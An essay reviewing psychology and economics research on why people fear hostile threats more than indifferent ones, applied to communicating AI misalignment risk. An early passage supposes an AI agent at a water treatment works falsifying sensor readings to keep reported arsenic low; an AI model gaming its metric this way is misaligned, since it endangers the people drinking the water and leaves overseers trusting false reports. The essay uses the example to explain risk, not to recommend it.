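# Why indifferent threats frighten the public less than hostile ones, and how to explain AI misalignment honestly

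## What separates an indifferent threat from a hostile one

People tend to react more strongly to harm that someone intends than to equal harm from nature, an accident or an agent that does not care. Psychologists have found parts of this pattern in experiments, and writers on terrorism, climate change and human extinction have used it to explain why some very large dangers attract so little public attention. The pattern matters for artificial intelligence because the AI system that many safety researchers worry about would not hate anyone but would do harm while pursuing some other goal. Someone who explains that danger accurately may be describing a kind of threat that people easily dismiss. It is hard to establish whether people do dismiss such threats, partly because unintended harm covers several different situations.

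### One harm, four causes

Suppose arsenic gets into a town's drinking water and a thousand people fall ill. It could get there in at least four ways:

1. Nature. Arsenic leaches out of the bedrock into the wells.
2. Accident. A company drills a borehole and opens a path from an arsenic-bearing layer to the wells. No one at the company foresaw it.
3. Indifference. A mine's managers know that its waste will reach the wells. They want the ore, and the illness downstream does not enter into their decision.
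4. Malice. Someone who wants the townspeople ill tips arsenic into the reservoir.

The illness is the same in each case, but the cases differ in what an agent knew and wanted. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, which sets out a framework for research on political blame, defines perceived intentionality in the same terms, as the actor knowing what the consequences would be and desiring them. The poisoner meets both conditions. The mine's managers knew about the harm but did not want it, the drilling company neither knew about it nor wanted it, and bedrock cannot know or want anything.

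A hostile threat comes from an agent that wants to cause harm, while an indifferent threat comes from an agent that pursues some other goal and gives no weight to the harm it causes. The public reacts less strongly to an indifferent threat than to a hostile one of equal size, a difference referred to here as "the gap".

Real cases are often borderline. If the drilling company never bothered to test the rock, people may blame it for a harm it should have foreseen, and the accident starts to look like indifference. An extortionist who poisons the water for a ransom cares about money and not about illness, but he needs the illness (or the fear of it) to get the money. He still belongs with the hostile cases, because his plan would fail if the townspeople were immune, while the mine's plan would work just as well.

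Two terms from AI safety roughly match this scheme. Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm on purpose, as when the poisoner gets a chatbot to help plan the attack on the reservoir. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent that runs the town's treatment works might learn in training to keep the reported arsenic level low, and find that falsifying the sensor readings is easier than filtering the water. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) divides AI risks the same way, placing power-seeking and deceptive behaviour under misalignment, and cyberattacks and political manipulation under malicious use. It also warns that a vastly superhuman system that faithfully served its controller would give that person near-absolute power, so solving misalignment would not prevent misuse.

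A misaligned AI fits the list imperfectly because it involves at least two agents. The AI at the treatment works is indifferent to the people who drink the water. Its makers may have made an honest mistake, or they may have known the risk and sold the system anyway. A listener can react to the AI or to the company, and the two belong in different places on the list.

### Who said that people discount the indifferent threat

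The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert gave an early popular account of the difference in *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006), a *Los Angeles Times* essay on climate change. He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks. First, such threats are intentional, and people are social animals, obsessed with what others are planning. Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost no one in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed between a quarter and half a million people. "Global warming isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame," Gilbert wrote. Second, the threats are immoral, in that they offend or disgust people, and disgust leads people to act. Third, they are immediate. Fourth, they arrive suddenly, whereas a slow enough change goes unnoticed.

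Gilbert wrote the essay in response to a newspaper editor's question, and he said on his Random House blog that the answers came quickly. The essay reports no experiment, and its main comparison could not isolate the effect of intent because terrorism and global warming differ on all four features. Anthrax and influenza are a closer comparison, but influenza is also familiar and returns every year.

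Global warming is also an odd example of a threat without a villain, because people cause it by burning fuel for other purposes, and by 2006 many of them knew that this warmed the planet. It is therefore more like the mine than the wells, and perhaps the nearest large precedent for how the public would react to an indifferent AI.

In a later interview carried by Spokane Public Radio, Gilbert put the point differently, saying the brain is "especially attuned to threats from agents". The change of wording matters for AI because a system that pursues its own goals is an agent by most accounts, whatever it feels about people. A misaligned AI should therefore frighten people if agency is enough to do so, but not if a wish to harm is also required. Gilbert had no reason to separate the two, because his examples were terrorists and dictators, who have both.

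Others repeated the idea in the same imprecise form. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2006), in *Perceived Risk vs. Actual Risk*, described an over-reaction to intentional actions and an under-reaction to "accidents, abstract events, and natural phenomena", a list with no obvious place for the mine. The economist Robin Hanson named the pattern in "The Bad Guy Bias", a blog post of 9 December 2008. MinibearRex (2012) reintroduced the post to readers of the forum LessWrong with a summary of its argument that people see tragedies caused by agents as worse than other tragedies, and so worry more about future catastrophes from malevolent agents than from unplanned events. The second claim narrows "agents" to "malevolent agents", which leaves out agents that act on a plan but without malevolence.

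The journalist Shankar Vedantam (2008) did mention it the day before Hanson's post, in *In the Face of Tragedy, Moral and Consequential Reasoning*. He contrasted the attacks in Mumbai, which had killed nearly 200 people and filled the world's news, with a cholera outbreak in Zimbabwe that had killed nearly 600 and received much less notice. He wrote that a tragedy seems worse when it is caused by a human hand, such as a terrorist's, than when it is caused by an act of nature, disease "or even human apathy". The comparison with apathy is the one that matters for AI. But he supported it with the psychologist Jonathan Baron's remark that people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. That is a different distinction, because people can act and still be indifferent, as the mine's managers are.

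Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) that few people would prefer to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need a world in which to get what they want. "If the Earth is destroyed," he concluded, "it will probably be by mistake." He argued from motives, without data, and his argument weakens as technology lets a very small number of people do enormous damage, because the rarity of people who want to destroy the world then offers less protection. Still, if Yudkowsky is right about the likely cause and Gilbert is right about attention, the public pays less attention to the more likely kind of catastrophe.

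### The comparison that researchers seldom make

Experiments on intent usually compare intended harm with unintended harm, and rarely include indifference. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, by the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones. According to Scientific American, participants in one of their studies read about a man who diverted a river and caused a water shortage, either by accident or on purpose. In an indifferent version, he would divert it to irrigate his own fields, knowing that the people downstream would go short.

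*When empathy leads to aggression* reports a similar contrast. Participants gave an average punishment rating of 55 for intentionally harming a person and 21 for doing so accidentally. Intentionally harming an object scored 37, so intention affected the ratings more than whether the target was a person. Here again, the study compared intentional harm with accidents, not with harm done out of indifference.

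According to *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, experiments have found that people view man-made hazards more negatively than natural ones with the same outcome. Examples of the man-made hazards include synthetic fertilisers and genetically modified food, whose makers wish nobody any harm. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to explain an indifferent AI, since it suggests that a human origin raises concern even without malice. It doesn't show how much malice would add to that concern. Even research on malicious hazards seems thin, judging by the title of Secher's (2016) doctoral thesis on how people perceive them, *Overhyped and Underresearched*.

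Some experiments test cases between the extremes. Staples, Plaks and Rutar (2024), in *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, gave 1,451 people stories about a killing and varied separately whether the killer had the end in mind and whether he had the means in mind. When he had only one of the two in mind, participants judged a member of a stigmatised racial or political group more harshly than someone else with the same mixed intent. Prior attitudes therefore seem to influence how people judge partly intended harm, although the study measured condemnation rather than fear. It would be interesting to know whether such attitudes make people judge a machine more or less harshly.

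None of this establishes how harshly people judge indifference. They might treat the mine's managers much like the drilling company, or nearly as harshly as the poisoner. In the first case, an honest account of misalignment starts at a disadvantage because the gap between indifference and hostility is wide, while in the second there is hardly any gap.

### Five reactions that can come apart

"Frightens people less" is also too vague to test. It could refer to any of five reactions that researchers can measure separately: how likely people think the harm is, how severe they think it would be, how afraid they feel, how angry they feel, and how much they would pay for prevention or support it politically.

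Risk perception is people's own judgement of how likely and how severe a danger is. *The COVID-19 Own Risk Appraisal Scale (CORAS)* treats likelihood and severity as distinct facets and cautions that perceived risk is not simply one multiplied by the other. Experience, emotion and ideology also affect it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits.

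Errors about likelihood are easy to mistake for an effect of intent. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which people wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. They also thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. The bad guy bias could seem to explain the first error but not the second, since accidents have no bad guy. A follow-up study found that the errors closely matched which deaths newspapers chose to report.

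The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong emotion can lead people to neglect probability entirely, so someone may fear an attack without thinking it at all probable. William Burns and Paul Slovic simulated how fear spreads through a community after a disaster and, according to the account in Cato Unbound, predicted much more fear after a terrorist attack than after a technological accident or a natural disaster. Their prediction does not imply that people expect more attacks than floods.

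People can be angry about a harm that no longer threatens them. If the mine closed ten years ago and the wells are clean, the townspeople may be furious even though they are safe. People can even judge a less harmful act more harshly. The psychologist Fiery Cushman told Vedantam that people think worse of someone who tried to kill a child and failed than of a drunk driver who killed one.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that Ames and Fiske suspect policymakers overspend on preventing murder and terrorism partly because intent makes the harm itself look larger. Willingness to pay is an unreliable measure, though. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, one group of business students would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home from Thailand, while another group would pay $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, including that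 flight. The students offered more to cover the more specific danger. Hostile threats often come with a specific story, so the story rather than the hostility may explain some of what people will pay to prevent them.

The same reactions also separate in studies of AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described a fictional AI named Corion to American adults, making it autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In the version with both traits, Corion decided for itself to stop doing calculations and read about the wind instead, an unthreatening change of goal. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, autonomy slightly raised the harm that people expected from AI in general. It explained only around 0.3% of the variation in answers, but it had also raised expected harm in an earlier experiment. Autonomy did not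 change support for cautious AI policy.

In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. They may have been thinking of what an adversary would do with AI, or they may have taken "risky" to mean that the technology was important. We can't tell which from the survey. Either way, a message that raised perceived risk could leave support for restraint unchanged or lower it.

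## Testing whether bad intent makes a danger look bigger

A fair test keeps the harm the same, changes only the reason behind it, and asks people how big the danger looks. Psychologists and economists have run such tests on how likely a harm seems, how severe it seems, and what people will give up to avoid it. Most of the tests found that a bad motive makes a danger look bigger. However, the effect on likelihood is modest, and in several tests the motive also gave participants a good reason to expect more harm.

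### A coin, a pie and a doctor

Some of the most direct evidence on likelihood comes from Relihan-Johnson's master's thesis, *What's Wrong is Wrisky* (2018), which began with a survey of 277 Californian students about ten political issues, from abortion to nuclear energy. The more immoral students found a practice, the likelier they thought it was to cause physical harm. The correlation ran from 0.25 for American military operations overseas to 0.66 for legal marijuana. But someone who believes nuclear plants are dangerous has a reason to object to them, so the survey can't show that the moral judgement came first.

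The second study therefore varied the intent. Online, 410 American adults read three short stories, each in a deliberate or an unintended version:

- Jason is on a free-fall ride with a quarter in his shirt pocket. Either he has forgotten it and it flies out as the ride drops, or he throws it because he thinks it would be funny to hit someone on the head.
- Jasmine bakes a custard pie for a work dinner with milk that is past its date. Either she doesn't know, or she notices and keeps quiet because she hates her co-workers.
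- Kevin is late for a flight, either because a car hit his on the way or because he stopped to gamble.

Readers then rated how likely it was that the coin would hit someone, that a co-worker would fall ill, or that Kevin would miss his plane. The deliberate versions averaged 3.77 on a 7-point scale and the unintended ones 3.29, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Moral condemnation of the same acts, also rated out of 7, averaged 5.77 and 3.49. Intent raised condemnation nearly five times as much as it raised perceived risk. Kevin's story on its own showed no reliable difference in perceived risk.

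Relihan-Johnson also asked how much of an imaginary $100 people would bet on the harm happening, with a winning bet doubling the stake. The average bets were $5.90 and $5.89. The thesis suggests that people did not take imaginary money seriously, or that the sums put them in a calculating frame of mind. A simpler explanation is that a double-or-nothing bet is only worth making if the harm is more likely than not. People should bet nothing whether they put the chance at 17% or 27%, so the bets could hardly have revealed a difference as small as the one in the ratings.

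In the third study, 595 visitors to the research site YourMorals.org gave their estimates as percentages. Relihan-Johnson used six stories, and each gave the character a bad motive, no particular motive or a good one. Readers put the chance of the coin hitting someone at 27.5% when Jason threw it at people, 17.0% when it flew out unnoticed, and 16.8% when he tried to stop it and failed.

This looks like a clear effect of malice, but an aimed coin really is likelier to hit someone than a coin that falls at random. The story changes Jason's motive, and in doing so it also changes what happens to the coin, because he now picks the moment and presumably throws towards the crowd. A reader who goes from 17% to 27.5% may just be reasoning sensibly about thrown objects. This is the aiming confound: when intent changes how an event unfolds, a higher estimate of likelihood may have nothing to do with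 moral disapproval. It is hard to design out, since people who want to hurt someone generally do aim. (How much extra worry that justifies is a separate matter.)

The pie story isolates malice best, because the milk is equally old whatever Jasmine feels about her colleagues. Readers put the chance of illness at 27.9% when she served the pie out of spite and 25.1% when she didn't know about the milk, which is not a reliable difference. The second study had found a small effect, with ratings for the same two versions differing by about half a point out of 7.

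In three of the six stories, readers gave a higher estimate when the motive was bad than when there was no particular motive. Two of those three were about a driver and a doctor. John, the driver, runs several yellow lights to get home and hide his cocaine before his wife and children arrive. Readers thought a crash was likelier than when he was simply in a hurry, but they did not think his driving was more immoral. This doesn't fit well with the theory that moral judgement drives the estimate. Readers may have suspected that John had tried the cocaine.

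The doctor matters most here because he is the closest the thesis comes to an indifferent agent. He prescribes a drug that is still in clinical trials and has unknown side effects. In the bad-intent version, he does it to win favour for an executive post at the drug's maker, and nothing in the story suggests that he wants his patient to suffer. Readers still thought a bad reaction was more likely than when he believed the drug was best for her or when the story gave no reason, so self-interest was enough to make the danger look bigger.

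But a form of the aiming confound applies here too, because a doctor who picks drugs to advance his career will probably pick worse drugs. The thesis also had no version in which the doctor wanted to hurt the patient, so we can't say whether readers would have found a malicious doctor much more dangerous than an ambitious one, or about equally dangerous.

### Children left alone

One way to avoid the aiming confound is to find a case where intent should make the harm less likely. Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) found such a case in *No Child Left Alone*, a series of six studies on parents who leave a child unsupervised.

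UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) describes a study in which participants rated the danger to a child left alone on a scale from 1 to 10. The scenarios ranged from a baby asleep for 15 minutes in a cool car in an underground garage to an 8-year-old reading in a coffee shop for 45 minutes. Within each scenario, only the reason for the mother's absence changed: a car had hit her and briefly knocked her out, or she had gone to work, to volunteer for a charity, to relax, or to meet a lover.

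Participants rated the child in least danger when an accident left the mother unconscious in the road, and in most danger when she left to meet a lover, according to Scientific American. If they had thought only about the child's safety, they should have rated the accident at least as dangerous as the other cases. A mother who plans to leave can choose a safe place, tell an older child what to do and decide when to come back, but an unconscious mother can't do any of this.

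Participants may have used the danger scale to express disapproval because they had no other way to do so. To check this, the researchers also asked for a separate moral judgement. If the explanation were right, this should have lowered the danger ratings, but they rose.

These studies are better evidence than the coin that a bad reason can raise perceived danger by itself, but they also have weaknesses. Participants may assume that a mother who slips away to an affair is careless in other ways, and that she did not choose the place carefully or tell the child anything. The ratings were also very high, which left little room for the reasons to make a difference. PsyPost's *New study examines why parents have become so afraid of leaving children* reports that the average was 6.99 and the most common answer was 10. The journal later published a correction to the article on these studies.

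None of these mothers wanted her child to come to harm. The one who met a lover accepted a risk to her child for the sake of something else, so she is more like the mine's managers than the poisoner, though she presumably cares about her child. If people see more danger whenever they disapprove of the reason for taking a risk, then a danger can look bigger without malice. This could matter for AI, because the public may disapprove of a company's reasons for releasing a system, whatever the system's own goals are.

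### Adding up the damage

Severity is easier to test than likelihood because people can judge harm that has already happened, and intent can no longer change that harm.

Ames and Fiske used this approach in the studies introduced earlier. In one, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Half read that he had made an honest mistake, and half that he had done it on purpose, hoping the losses would make everyone work harder. The employees suffered the same fairly ordinary consequences in both versions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases* lists worries about debt, postponed holidays and a dip in credit ratings. The employees did not know his motive, so it could not have upset them. According to Scientific American, readers still rated the harm 39% higher when it was deliberate.

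The chief executive may not have enjoyed his employees' losses, but his plan depended on them, so he counts as hostile, like the extortionist.

Someone who calls an act "very harmful" may partly mean that it was very wrong, so Ames and Fiske asked people to estimate a sum with a correct answer. In this experiment, 55 people read about a water shortage and then saw seven costs in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. The true total was $2,862. People who had read that the shortage was unintended estimated $2,753 on average, while people who had read that a man diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120, which is 79% too high.

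Published accounts disagree about the unintended version. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought. These accounts leave unclear whether the experiment compared malice with a human accident or with a natural event.

To test whether people had inflated the total to punish the man, Ames and Fiske ran the experiment again and paid for accurate answers, so anyone who padded the figure on purpose would earn less. They also gave people a separate box for punitive damages. People still overestimated the total when the harm was deliberate. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* attributes the whole effect to a wish to blame someone. Ames and Fiske's later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, introduced more direct measures of that wish, adapted from animal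 research.

People who read about the unintended shortage came within about 4% of the right answer, and only the other group was far off. Relihan-Johnson's estimates follow a similar pattern, since a bad motive sometimes raised them but a good motive never lowered them below the version with no particular motive. If this holds more widely, the gap exists mainly because people exaggerate hostile threats, and much less because they underestimate other threats. That would make it easier to explain an indifferent AI, because listeners might judge the danger roughly correctly. However, the river experiment averaged fewer than 30 people per group, and adding up a list of known costs is very different from judging a catastrophe that has not happened.

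Other researchers have since found the same basic effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) had 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people with no legal training read stories in which one person harmed another, either deliberately or by accident. The deliberate and accidental stories covered an equivalent range of injuries, but all three groups rated the deliberate harms as more severe.

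One might hope that judges would be better at separating the injury from the intent, and the paper does describe the legal professionals as less biased about accidents. They rated accidental harm as less severe than the untrained group did. But they rated deliberate harm about the same, so the distance between their two ratings was wider than the untrained group's. If the gap is the problem, legal training seems to have made it worse. (The question asked how harmful the person's action was, which is open to the same worry about elastic ratings as the story of the chief executive.)

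In another study, *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants judged the harm done by someone's use of another group's culture. They rated it 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 when they learned nothing about the intentions, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Good intentions made the harm look smaller here, unlike in Relihan-Johnson's stories. But cultural appropriation is an unusual kind of harm because an insult, unlike arsenic, may really hurt more when someone means it.

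Bad intent may even change how people see the victim. Scientific American reports experiments by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Some participants read that a nurse had unplugged Ann's food supply to make money, and others that the nurse had taken good care of her. The first group thought Ann was more conscious and more able to feel pain. When the researchers compared a nurse who cut off the food on purpose with one who did it by accident, people again thought Ann had more of a mind if the act was deliberate. People also attributed more awareness to a robot or a corpse that someone had mistreated. The nurse who wanted money is another character who harms someone in pursuit of a different goal, but the researchers did not compare her with a spiteful nurse.

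### Lightning or a power line

Most experiments that compare natural hazards with man-made ones leave out malice, so they show how strongly people react to a human cause alone.

Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, gave 185 people, mostly students, ten pairs of mishaps. The mishaps in each pair had the same outcome, but one had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one. For example, a severe rash came from either poison ivy or formaldehyde, and thirty elderly people died from either a heat wave or carbon monoxide. Participants chose which mishap they would prefer and which seemed scarier, more dangerous and more likely, among other things.

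Participants preferred the natural version in all ten pairs. More of them called the artificial version more dangerous in nine pairs, and scarier in eight. But the artificial version seemed likelier in only five pairs, while the natural one seemed likelier in four and the last showed no clear difference. People with a stronger preference for natural hazards were no more inclined to think the artificial ones likely. In these results, as theory allows, how much people feared a hazard did not simply follow how likely they thought it was.

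Only one pair, a puncture wound from a stabbing and one from a dog bite, included an unmistakably hostile cause. Of the 182 people who answered, 140 found the stabbing scarier and 21 the dog bite. But 142 thought the dog bite was more likely, and 13 the stabbing. At least in this case, people found the hostile threat scarier without overestimating how often it happens.

The stabbing did not produce an unusually large majority, either. Carbon monoxide scared 148 of 181 people more than a heat wave, and formaldehyde scared 146 of 183 more than poison ivy, although no one in those stories meant any harm. These numbers don't measure how much scarier people found one danger than the other, so malice may still have added a good deal of fear. But an artificial cause was clearly enough to make most people find a danger scarier than a natural one.

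In the pair from the paper's title, 127 people found lightning scarier and only 27 the power line, yet 86 would rather have been burned by the lightning and 28 by the power line. People seem to prefer natural causes for some reason besides fear, and Rudski and colleagues found that the preference remained after they accounted for how scary, dangerous and bad each version seemed. They could not trace it to blame either. A second group of 91 people held a perpetrator more responsible in the artificial version of nine of the ten pairs, but the preference was not reliably strongest in the pairs with the most blame. With only ten pairs, the researchers could easily have missed a real connection.

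Siegrist and Sütterlin's *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (2014) reports four further experiments. People judged the same outcome, such as a given number of dead birds, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Participants also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about the risks. People build both, so human origin can't fully explain the results, and Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute the difference to the feelings each technology already arouses.

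Those feelings may come partly from culture. In *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, 531 Germans rated the risk from pesticides, genetically modified food and other man-made hazards at 3.8 out of 6, and the risk from lightning, swimming accidents and similar hazards at 3.1. The survey did not match the hazards for actual harm, so this gap is weak evidence of bias. But people who saw nature as benevolent and humans as disturbing its balance were especially likely to see the man-made hazards as risky. An AI system is also man-made, so it might attract some of this suspicion whatever its goals are.

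### The price of trusting a person

People can rate a danger as 6 instead of 5 without giving anything up. Economists have instead studied what people will give up to avoid a risk that comes from another person, and their method also deals with the aiming confound.

In *Social Risk*, Butler and Miller (2014) adapted an earlier game and ran it with 158 students at Bocconi University in Milan. Each student could get a safe €10 or take a gamble that depended on an anonymous partner. In the good outcome, both got €15. In the bad outcome, the student got €8 and the partner got €22. Each student stated the smallest share of partners who would have to choose the good outcome for her to take the gamble. If the true share was at least that high, she got the gamble. Otherwise, she got the €10.

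So she didn't have to guess how many partners would cheat. Her answer set the minimum odds she would accept, whatever the true share turned out to be. If she demanded better odds from a person than from a machine, it should be because she minded losing to a person more, not because she expected to lose more often.

A student who cared only about her average winnings would accept the gamble whenever 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is at least 10, which means a probability *p* of at least two-sevenths, or about 29%. The students wanted much better odds, asking for 47% on average when a random device chose on the partner's behalf and 54% when the partner chose.

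For someone who values every euro equally, those 7 percentage points are worth about 50 cents (0.07 times the €7 between the good outcome and the bad one). The difference is small and only just passed a one-tailed significance test (p = 0.048). Butler and Miller cite larger premiums of 11 and 22 points from earlier experiments in Switzerland and the United States. Butler and Miller had made the human and random versions of the game more alike, and they suggest that differences in procedure may account for part of the earlier effect.

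Two more versions help explain what the students were paying to avoid. In one, the partner picked a cell from a row of 17 without knowing that any money depended on it. The students asked for 50%, which was not reliably different from what they asked for with the random device, so they did not seem to object to human control as such. In the other, the partner knew about the money but could not see which cells held the good outcome and which the bad. The students asked for only 37%, so they preferred a possibly greedy partner who had to choose blindly over pure chance.

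Butler and Miller think this may be *schadenfreude*, pleasure at the idea of a would-be cheat being fair by mistake. They concede that the students may equally have been forgiving, since a partner who chooses blindly may mean well and still do harm. The published version, *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, concludes that intentions are crucial to the premium and that the dislike of betrayal is separate from any dislike of giving up control.

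The partner is indifferent to the student, although the word "betrayal" makes him sound hostile. He betrays her to get €22 instead of €15, and he would take the extra money just as happily if she lost nothing. The students wanted better odds when he could steer the outcome than when it was left to chance.

If the same is true of machines, a capable AI with conflicting goals should bother people more than a random malfunction does, while one they think is incompetent might bother them less. This is far from certain, because people may not feel that software can betray them.

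### Where indifference appears

The doctor and the game partner are the clearest cases of indifference in these experiments, and people reacted more strongly to both than to chance or an unstated motive. Neither experiment included a hostile agent, so they suggest that indifference strengthens people's reactions to a danger but don't show how much stronger the reactions to malice would be. In the table, "partly" marks characters who put another goal first but may still have given some weight to the victim, or whose plan may have needed the harm.

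| Study | Comparison | Reaction measured | Size of effect | True indifference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relihan-Johnson, Study 2 | Deliberate or unintended act, three stories | Likelihood, 1 to 7 | 3.77 against 3.29; no difference in imaginary bets | No |
| Relihan-Johnson, Study 3, coin | Coin thrown at people or lost unnoticed | Likelihood, 0 to 100% | 27.5% against 17.0%, with the aiming confound | No |
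| Relihan-Johnson, Study 3, pie | Old milk served from spite or in ignorance | Likelihood, 0 to 100% | 27.9% against 25.1%, not reliable | No |
| Relihan-Johnson, Study 3, doctor | Doctor with a career motive or no stated motive | Likelihood, 0 to 100% | Higher for the career motive | Yes, but no hostile doctor |
| *No Child Left Alone* | Mother away by accident or for one of four planned reasons | Danger, 1 to 10 | Lowest for the accident, highest for meeting a lover | Partly |
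| Ames and Fiske, chief executive | Pay lost on purpose or by mistake | Severity, 0 to 100 | 39% higher when deliberate | No |
| Ames and Fiske, river | Water diverted on purpose or an unintended shortage | Sum of listed costs | $5,120 against $2,753; true total $2,862 | No |
| Baez and colleagues | Deliberate or accidental injury | Severity, 1 to 9 | Higher when deliberate in all three groups | No |
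| *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* | Bad, unstated or good intent | Perceived harm | 4.49, 2.99 and 2.32 | No |
| Nurse study in Scientific American | Nurse who starves a patient for money or cares for her | Patient's capacity for pain and awareness | Higher when the nurse starves her | Partly |
| Rudski and colleagues | Artificial or natural cause, ten pairs | Danger, fear and likelihood | Artificial more dangerous in 9 pairs, scarier in 8, likelier in 5 | No |
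| Siegrist and Sütterlin | Same outcome from humans or nature | Negative evaluation | Worse when humans caused it | No |
| Butler and Miller | Self-interested partner or random device | Lowest acceptable odds of a good outcome | 54% against 47% | Yes, but no hostile partner |

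## What dread measures and what it leaves out

People in Rudski's study found carbon monoxide scarier than a heat wave, although nobody meant any harm in either case, so something besides malice must make a danger frightening. Risk researchers usually call it dread, by which they mean a cluster of ratings that mark a danger as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, rather than the everyday feeling. A misaligned AI could have all four properties, so if dread were all that mattered, people would not need to think it malicious to fear it.

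### From questionnaires to a map

The method grew out of work by the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 used historical data to infer which risks society accepts. He concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly, giving 76 members of the League of Women Voters a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

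Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans and kept closely to the original wording. Besides judging how risky or how beneficial each item was overall, everyone rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales, which asked:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
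- how precisely science knows it
- whether skill or diligence can prevent death or serious injury
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel "great dread"
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers then average the answers for each hazard. If three people rate dam failures 5, 6 and 7 for being uncontrollable, dam failures get a 6 on that scale. An invented example with four hazards and four scales shows the next step.

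| Hazard | Uncontrollable | Catastrophic | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A new sweetener | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Dam failure | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A microbe escaping from a laboratory | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The ratings for "uncontrollable" and "catastrophic" rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.92, and so do those for "new" and "unknown to science". Ratings from different pairs have a correlation of only 0.19 or −0.19. Two numbers can therefore replace the four with little loss of information. Factor analysis is a way to find such groups of scales in a larger, messier table.

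The researchers place a hazard on the map by comparing its ratings with the average and combining the differences, giving more weight to the scales most closely tied to each factor. This example uses equal weights and leaves out the adjustment a real analysis makes for how widely the ratings on each scale spread. Every column averages 4. Dam failure is 2 points above average for "uncontrollable" and 3 above for "catastrophic", so it scores 2.5 on dread. It is 2 and 3 points below average on the other two scales, so it scores −2.5 on unfamiliarity. The escaped microbe scores 2.5 on both. If terrorists released the same microbe and it spread in the same way, it would presumably get the same four ratings and the same position on the map.

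With the real ratings, two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in the repeat. In 1978 the dread factor consisted mainly of fatal consequences, gut-level dread and catastrophe, while control and voluntariness belonged mostly to the other factor. Later studies by the same researchers found control and voluntariness in the dread factor instead, as did Fox-Glassman and Weber.

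### No question about motives

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) brought a larger map of 81 hazards to a wide readership. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, describe such a map, based on 18 scales. A hazard at the dread end is:

- uncontrollable
- dreaded
- globally catastrophic
- fatal
- inequitable
- catastrophic
- a high risk to future generations
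- hard to reduce
- increasing
- involuntary
- a threat to the person answering

At the unfamiliar end are hazards that are hard to observe, unknown to the people exposed, delayed, new and unknown to science.

None of these scales measures whether anyone wants the harm. The "involuntary" scale measures whether the victims chose the risk, and victims of an earthquake are as unwilling as victims of a bombing. Factor analysis can't reveal a missing scale, because it only condenses the ratings people were asked to give.

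The omission made sense for a list of technologies such as pesticides and X-rays. Handguns were the only item of the original 30 that people commonly use to kill on purpose. In the 2013 ratings, handguns ranked highest for overall risk but averaged 4.36 for gut-level dread, slightly below commercial aviation (4.49) and surgery (4.58), even though surgeons are trying to help.

There is some evidence that people notice malice even though the scales don't measure it. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar 18 hazards were, without telling them what basis to use. According to Slovic and colleagues, people judged homicide to be similar to terrorism and war, although its profile on the standard scales was very different from theirs. The three formed a group of violent acts, separate from accidents, diseases and technological disasters.

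### Why dread can't explain the gap

People can dread a hazard even when nobody intends the harm. Reactor operators do not want a meltdown, yet of the 30 items in the 2013 study, nuclear power rated highest for gut-level dread and for fatal consequences, and second highest for catastrophe. An AI system that pursues a goal other than harming people, and that nobody can stop, should fall in the same region of the map.

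Slovic and colleagues report that lay people see a hazard as riskier, and want it regulated more strictly, the higher it scores on dread. Experts' judgements follow expected deaths more closely. Students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th.

If a hostile threat and an indifferent one have the same ratings for control, catastrophe, fatality and choice, any difference in how people react to them must come from something else.

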